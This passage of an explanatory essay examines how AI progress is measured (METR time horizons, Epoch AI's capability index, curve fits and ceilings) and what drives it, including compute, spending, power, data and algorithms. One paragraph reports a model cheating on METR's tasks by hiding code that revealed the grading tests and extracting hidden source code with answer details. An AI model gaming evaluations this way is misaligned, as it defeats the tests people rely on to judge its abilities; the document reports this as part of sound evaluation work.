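But changing the tasks also made progress look faster. In the January revision, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Lowering the early estimates and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. This accounts for most of the difference between 165 and 131 days, since both figures cover the same period and mostly the same models.

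The starting year matters even more. If only models since 2024 are counted, the doubling time on the January tasks is 89 days, which would multiply the horizon by 17 in a year instead of by seven. Kwa and colleagues' first measurements covered only 2023 and 2024, and gave a doubling time of about six months for the two years together but about three months for 2024 alone. They decided that no extrapolation from such a short record would be robust, so they wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds in order to include older models. The lower end of the six-year trend therefore depends on very small tasks, some of them multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with a day of programming.

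### Why the growth rate is more reliable than the horizon

The human times are much less certain than they look on the chart. About four people attempted a typical task, and Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the task lengths in the January suite are an expert's estimate, not a measured time. The times are even less certain for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time.

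*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much this uncertainty affects the results. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it sets a task's length, which makes tasks that people often fail look easier than they are. Correcting for this raises the horizons by 28–47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

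Doubling times depend on ratios. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the number of months between doublings stays the same. Errors in the human times distort the doubling time only if they differ proportionally between short and long tasks. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR.

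Longer tasks are also not always much harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the chart probably exaggerates their progress in those two years. This effect can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to about a week.

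### Running out of tasks

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed over 80% of METR's tasks. According to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few that remain, and one or two unusual ones can change it a great deal. Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. The January revision doubled their number, and the upper limit for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

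In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. For some months, nobody could use the most closely watched measure of AI progress to tell how good the best models were.

Harder tests cost more to build because people have to do them first. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. In 2024, GPQA's cost of about a hundred thousand dollars shocked many academics. A benchmark that takes many months to build may also be too easy by the time it is ready.

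The researcher expected that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could show that a leading model lacked dangerous abilities. Low scores used to provide some reassurance, which is lost once models score near the maximum.

Cheating can also affect a model's measured horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these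 attempts.

A model's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks, and a third of those passes involve cheating. With *b* at 0.6, counting them as passes gives a success rate of 60% and a horizon of about 13 hours. Counting them as failures gives 40% and about 5 hours, and throwing them out gives 50% and 8 hours. None of these is clearly right, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR uses both software and people to look for suspicious attempts, and several reviewers check them before it publishes a result, but some cheating may still go unnoticed.

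### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's method doesn't require anyone to time people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it keeps up to date. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

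The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. A student who gets half of a hard paper right is probably better than one who gets half of an easy paper right. But nobody knows in advance exactly how hard each paper is or how good each student is. Item response theory estimates both at once, by looking for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the marks. Ho and colleagues treat models as the students and benchmarks as the papers:

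score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Two benchmarks can be put on the same scale if some model has been tested on both. Suppose *a* is 1 for each, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, the model's capability is one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second is two units harder. If another model scores 50% on the second benchmark, it is one unit more capable than the first model, even if it was never tested on the first benchmark. Chains of these overlaps can connect models that have no benchmark in common.

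The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They set the scale's arbitrary zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

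The same progress can look slow or fast depending on the benchmark. A year's improvement raises a model's score from 50% to about 63% on a benchmark where *a* is 1, and from 50% to 84% on one where *a* is 3. This is a good reason not to judge the speed of AI progress from the rise in any one score.

Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's horizons. Their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the single benchmarks they could check. A rise of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023. (The paper's main text gives about five months, but its formula gives four.) The agreement is encouraging, but the measures are not independent, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data and both measures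 depend mainly on tests that a computer can mark.

In a November report, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The index treats ability as a single number, though Ho and colleagues admit that it is not. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The index probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

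### What both measures leave out

Neither measure covers every component of a capability gap, because both METR's measure and the ECI leave out time and cost. METR counts a success the same whether the agent took ten minutes or ten hours, and a hundredfold drop in the price of a task would not change either trend line.

Neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI can show how far machines have moved beyond people. METR chose tasks that people had finished and set the pass marks at a human standard, so an agent that writes a much better program than any human could gets the same mark as one that just meets the standard. A model that passed every task would have an extremely long horizon, but this would show only that it could do what the human experts had done. The ECI has no such limit, but it contains no human score, so it cannot show where the best person would be. Its steps may not even be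 equal. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another.

Real work is also messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals or having to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many applied to each of their longer tasks. The average was 3.2 and the maximum was 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional feature reduced agents' success rate by about eight percentage points. Agents improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which is fairly good evidence that the trend is not limited to the tidiest work, though no task was as messy as research. In the November update, METR included tasks that require judgement, and models still did worse than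 people on them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a similar warning about recent gains. It found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

Time horizons also depend on which people are timed. METR timed experts who were new to the job, and an employee who knows the code can be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues compared the two on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times, so a one-week horizon means a week's work for a capable newcomer.

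### The missing link to image classifiers

Neither series goes back further than the early GPT models, so neither measures progress since AlexNet. Both methods need old and new systems to take some of the same tests. AlexNet could not read an instruction, so it could not attempt even METR's three-second questions. METR's method could barely handle GPT-2, which could not read enough text at once to use METR's agent software. METR gave it a score of zero on every task except the very short ones.

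Epoch AI's method has the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues required scores on at least four benchmarks, and ImageNet alone would be a very weak link between AlexNet and current models, even though many of them can label photographs. ImageNet scores also stop rising once programs reach the limit set by its faulty labels. Even without that limit, using ImageNet as the link would mean treating skill at naming dog breeds and skill at programming as the same quantity.

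Measuring image recognition by the time a person needs doesn't make it comparable with programming tasks. Karpathy labelled ImageNet pictures at about one a minute, and AlexNet got about 84% of them right in 2012. By METR's definition, AlexNet's horizon for labelling pictures was over a minute, which is longer than GPT-3's horizon for programming tasks eight years later. Combining the two records would wrongly suggest that AI got worse between 2012 and 2020.

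## Which curve fits the data, and how far ahead it can be read

Most of the points in METR's series and the ECI date from 2023 or later, and many different curves fit so few points closely. Some imply that AI will complete year-long tasks before 2029 and others that it never will, so a curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later results. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizon, so on that measure a straight line means a constant doubling time and an upward bend means a shrinking one.

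The simplest of the eight candidate curves was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could change slope once. The other five could steepen over time. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to earlier results and measuring how well it predicted later ones, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's horizons, it first fitted the curves to results up to January 2024 and measured their errors over the next six months. It then added the next model's result and repeated this until the data ran out. A curve with many adjustable parts can match old results closely and still predict badly, which this method reveals. Epoch AI also measured errors over periods of up to a year, but it chose six months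 as the main test in advance so that it could not pick the period that suited a favourite curve.

Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

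The pair of lines relies on hindsight. Someone fitting curves in January 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line, because o1 was still eight months away. The pair therefore describes the last break in the trend well but cannot predict the next one. The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but it cannot show whether progress will level off, because none of the eight candidate curves has a ceiling.

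METR's original seven-month doubling time has also been tested on new data, and it predicted too little growth. One of the researchers behind it wrote in a January 2026 note (METR, 2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out, while a seven-month doubling time predicts growth of 2.4 times. The three-month doubling time for 2024 alone, which Kwa and colleagues had thought too fragile to extrapolate, came closer, predicting eightfold growth. The seven-month trend then fell short again. Cotra calculated in early 2026 that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but the November update by Kinniment and colleagues put it at about a working week.

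In both cases the shorter, more recent record gave the better forecast, which is a reason to give it more weight. But that record rests on very little data. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks one to four hours long in the original set, and the best models of 2025 had horizons in that range.

### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Its usual formula is:

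*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *h* is the horizon at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth, and *m* is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula becomes ordinary exponential growth, *h* ≈ *L* exp(−*km*) exp(*kt*). The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product *L* exp(−*km*), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives the same early curve. Early data can therefore determine the doubling time, but not the ceiling.

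Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 487 | 84 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 98 |

After a year, a ceiling of 100 hours would leave the horizon only about 7% lower than it would be without one. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from less than half the estimate to more than five times it, so a 7% difference would be too small to detect.

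METR says it did not fit an S-curve to its results partly because growth shows no sign of slowing and small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. Both points are right, but they also make steady growth so far very weak evidence of a high ceiling. Even perfect measurements would give little warning of a slowdown. In this example, growth falls from 90% of its original rate to 50% in about 13 months.

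### A predicted plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 leading models, the last from November 2025.

Ge and colleagues first fitted a single S-curve and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. METR's researchers had also fitted one, but found a midpoint far in the future. The disagreement probably comes from how they measured errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so being 10% wrong about a two-hour horizon counts as 144, while a tenfold error, such as predicting one minute for a six-second horizon, counts as less than 1. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR uses logarithms, which give a tenfold error the same weight at any length.

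Their main proposal splits capability into two parts:

horizon = *a* × base × (1 + *b* × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model has without reasoning training. Base and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. In the fitted version, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. On this account, growth on METR's chart is steady because separate advances each take off as the previous one slows. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows quickly until the last midpoint and then levels off. The growth rate of that simplified product can only fall, so it could not produce the speed-up that Epoch AI found. The fitted version can, because the reasoning term adds very little until it takes off.

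The two-part model matched the horizons better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340. This is weak support, because the researchers tested the model on the data they had fitted it to, it has more adjustable parameters, and the errors are again measured in minutes, whereas METR's line was not designed to minimise error in minutes. The researchers acknowledge all this and offer the model as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast.

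Like Epoch AI, they attribute the recent speed-up to reasoning models. But Epoch AI's second line continues into the future at the same slope, while their second S-curve flattens unless another advance as large as reasoning arrives.

The single S-curve failed first. Its ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling must be below about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about seven hours, which was still within the interval for Opus 4.6 because that interval began at 5.3 hours. A horizon of a working week in November was far above the raised ceiling.

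The two-part model took longer to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. The November update, four and a half months later, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with no sign of flattening. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold speed-up estimate, also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

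So the plateau did not arrive when predicted. The conditional claim, that growth will stop unless another big advance arrives, is harder to refute because its supporters can say that some advance of 2026 was the one required. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify beforehand what counts as an advance as big as reasoning.

### Task length and difficulty

METR's chart gives equal space to every doubling of task length. This makes sense if each doubling makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time it takes humans with a flexible curve fitted to the results, using the same curve for every system.

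To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise more closely, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted success on each group with a curve fitted to the other four. Both versions of their model predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises, most affected six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

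The same paper contains the best reply to this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, rescaled the result to fit METR's chart, and found that the two sets of points were almost identical (*R*² = 0.996). A system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, so one flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's chart therefore tracks ability on these tasks well, even though the number of minutes it gives for some older models is doubtful.

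The effect on extrapolation is larger because the longest of the 228 tasks takes about 30 hours, and beyond that, difficulty could rise very slowly or very steeply with task length. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises would make horizons rise quickly even if models were improving no faster than before, while a steep rise in difficulty would make progress seem to stall.

### Whether capability has a unit

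*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that whether AI capability is growing exponentially depends on the choice of axis, because no measure of AI has a unit that represents the same amount at every level, as a degree Celsius does for warming. For the same models, the ECI rises in roughly a straight line, while METR's horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. METR's own results can also be drawn either way. Each additional 6% of tasks that a model passes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon, so steady growth in the score is exponential growth in hours.

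Lewis thinks this is mostly a fact about people. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child can answer a times-table question in seconds but might need years to answer one from a doctoral exam. A doctoral student is much better at mathematics than the child, but few people would say millions of times better. Measuring capability in hours gives odd results for AI too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so by this measure the step between them was larger than all the progress in AI before it.

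The measured speed of progress also depends on the choice of scale. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's definition over the same period. Reliability falls on longer tasks for both people and models, so a small improvement in a model can greatly change the task length at which the two reliability curves cross.

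Lewis also doubts that progress sped up in 2024. METR's set combines a group of very short tasks with groups of longer ones. A long task needs many steps to go right, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. Models improving at a steady rate would therefore seem to speed up when they moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and the share of tasks passed did start rising faster at about that point. The ECI may have a similar problem, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test reasoning. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, is a single benchmark that doesn't combine different groups in this way. If Lewis is right, three of Epoch AI's measures may share a distortion instead of confirming one another. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive,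 because a real speed-up could produce the same pattern.

The best reply is that many useful forecasts don't need a unit of capability. One such forecast is when AI will complete half of the tasks that take an expert a year. Stretching or squeezing the axis moves the data and the one-year mark together, so the forecast date stays the same. Lewis accepts that time and money have real units, but doubts that a longer horizon translates neatly into economic value. The reply works even if the 2024 speed-up came from the change in tasks. The recent slope would then be specific to long tasks, and future tasks will be long, so it would still be the better guide to future horizons.

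The choice of axis still matters, because extending a straight line in hours gives a very different forecast from extending one in the logarithm of hours. METR compared the two on models up to March 2025, and the logarithmic version fitted much better. Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about how far AI will surpass people, because those claims require a way to measure that distance, and hours of human work cannot provide one for tasks that no human can do.

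### From two days' work to a year's

In May 2026, METR's measurements of time horizon reached about 16 hours, or two working days, the limit of what its tasks could measure reliably. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would be 125 times as long, which is about seven more doublings.

| Doubling time | Months to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Constant at 7 months | 49 |
| Constant at 4.3 months | 30 |
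| Constant at 3.6 months | 25 |
| 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 34 |
| 3.6 months, then each takes 20% longer | 46 |
| 3.6 months, then each takes 10% less time | 19 |
| 3.6 months at first, on an S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 29 |
| 3.6 months at first, on an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | never |

Counting from May 2026, the three constant rates give dates of June 2030, November 2028 and June 2028. ErnestScribbler calculated that the starting point could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings and would shift the date by about four months at the fastest rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes a bigger difference. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80% horizon, and a gap of that size adds about nine months.

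Bends in the curve matter more, and they are hard to detect early. The first two doublings take 7.6 months if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, and 6.8 months if each takes 10% less time. Nobody could detect that three-week difference from a few model releases, yet the two paths reach a working year about 15 months apart. The faster path would also have to slow down within 36 months, because infinitely many of its shrinking doublings would fit into that time.

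An S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours delays a time horizon of one working year by only about four months, while one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours never reaches it. At a horizon of 40 hours, where models were in November, the doubling times on the two curves differ by less than four days. The relation between task length and difficulty adds more uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch of almost four doublings in task length over which difficulty hardly rises. Another like it between two days and a year would let models get through more than half the doublings in that range very quickly.

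Epoch AI tested its curves mainly at six months and never beyond a year, so a 25-month forecast is more than twice as long as any it tested. A one-year forecast is better supported. From a horizon of one working week in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about three weeks of work a year later, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about ten. The recent record supports the higher figure. Either figure applies only to tasks like METR's, most of which a program can score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

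## What drove the progress and whether it can continue

The 3.6-month doubling time will last only as long as its causes do. AI systems have improved because developers used more training compute, spent more money, found more and better data, and invented better methods. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning and given models more computing time per answer. Several of these causes will likely reach limits by about 2030.

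### Scaling laws

While a language model is training, researchers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. If the model gave the correct word a probability *p*, the loss on that word is −ln *p*, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. A scaling law relates the average loss to the resources used in training. In its simplest form:

*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*α*)

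*C* is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the constants *k* and *α* by experiment. The values measured for *α* are small: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got 0.093 for small transformers, and an earlier study with different data got 0.154.

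With *α* at 0.093, cutting the removable part of the loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)^(1/0.093), or about 3.1, times as much compute. Each further 10% cut multiplies compute by 3.1 again, so ten cuts take about 83,000 times the original compute and still leave 35% of the removable loss. Even with *α* at 0.154, ten cuts take about 940 times as much. Steady gains therefore require multiplying compute, and a developer who added the same amount every year would wait longer for each 10% cut than for the last.

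But loss doesn't measure ability directly, and a slightly lower loss can make the difference between a program that fails and one that runs. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites a finding that training compute and time horizons, which measure ability in hours of human work, both historically grew about three to four times a year. By this measure, ability has grown roughly in proportion to compute.

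A fuller scaling law separates the size of the model from the amount of data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this version:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and compute is about 6*ND*. The exponents differ from the one in the simpler formula. If the text runs out, the last term stops falling, however large the model becomes.

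### Computing power and the money behind it

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending more and a quarter from better chips.

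Budgets can't grow at that rate for long. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $525 billion in five years.

Part of the extra compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If a run would take more than about nine months, a developer would probably do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Leading developers are due to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips at once.

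The supply of chips is growing more slowly than leading developers' use of them. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

For now, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. At those rates, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. The company figures are tentative, but no developer's compute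 can grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely.

After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even with better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US economic output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled annually, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because even flat spending would add chips for years.

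Electricity is another constraint. AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. At that rate, OpenAI alone would reach about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which would mean 2.5-fold growth a year if the figure were 12.

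Plans for the largest single sites also suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean doubling about every eleven months. Another site could reach that capacity sooner, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so construction would need to be under way already.

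Money may run short before electricity does. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 meant that companies had to give up more of their ownership to raise the same amount, and it may also have made lenders more cautious.

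No effect on computing power is visible yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but the Anthropic figures stop at the end of September. Because large data centres take a long time to build, a lasting fall in investment would mainly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and later.

### Data

Developers train language models mostly on text from the web, which is in finite supply. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good text (a token is a word or part of one) and expects developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Developers use compute most efficiently when they increase model size and data in equal proportion, so a fivefold yearly increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, a developer that trained on 30 trillion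 tokens would need all 300 trillion less than three years later.

Better training text can partly make up for the lack of more text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared seven public methods for building language models, one from each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 one helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Making both switches helped as much as an increase of about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

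The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were filtering text from across the web with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

This source of progress may be running out. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections are selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to what anyone can gain by selecting more carefully. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text.

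AI-generated text is one possible way round the shortage, but Patel and Han did not test it. Distillation, one form of this approach, trains a small model on a larger model's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up with less compute, but it doesn't by itself show that the best models can keep improving, since someone must train the larger model first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined several possible data shortages and concluded that they would slow AI progress without stopping it.

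### How much came from better methods

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained later image classifiers, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Chips improving at the traditional rate of a doubling every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

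Many of the techniques behind this gain were not specific to photographs. Transformers, for example, also use connections that skip layers. In translation, the transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier. This is fairly good evidence that some methods carry over from images to language, though Hernandez and Brown warn that certain reasoning tasks might benefit much less.

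Their method counts compute savings only after a system has first reached the chosen level of accuracy, so it leaves out the work that made AlexNet's accuracy possible. That work may have saved far more compute than the later refinements.

The measured rate also depends on the accuracy level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results and found that compute requirements halved about every nine months, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months. But in the model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Old methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any new method that reaches it appears to save an enormous amount.

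Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much methods, compute and data each contributed to higher accuracy. Because the estimates depend on which change is made first, they averaged over every possible order. Methods accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network from 2015, but only 25–35% of the improvement from the networks of the mid-2010s to later, larger ones.

For language models, Ho and colleagues found from 231 models that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is close to the rate for images, which suggests that the pace of invention carried over to language, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match could be luck. The rate implies that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the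 same years. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and the rest to methods.

They did not observe a 22,000-fold saving directly, and they warn that some inventions may help only large models. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues that their growth rate could be as much as nine times too high, because they assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Across all the studies Epoch AI collected, estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's author guesses about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but finds it hard to see where so much progress could come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, even though their designs are not that different.

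Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by experiment. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by only a factor of 7.9 at small scale.

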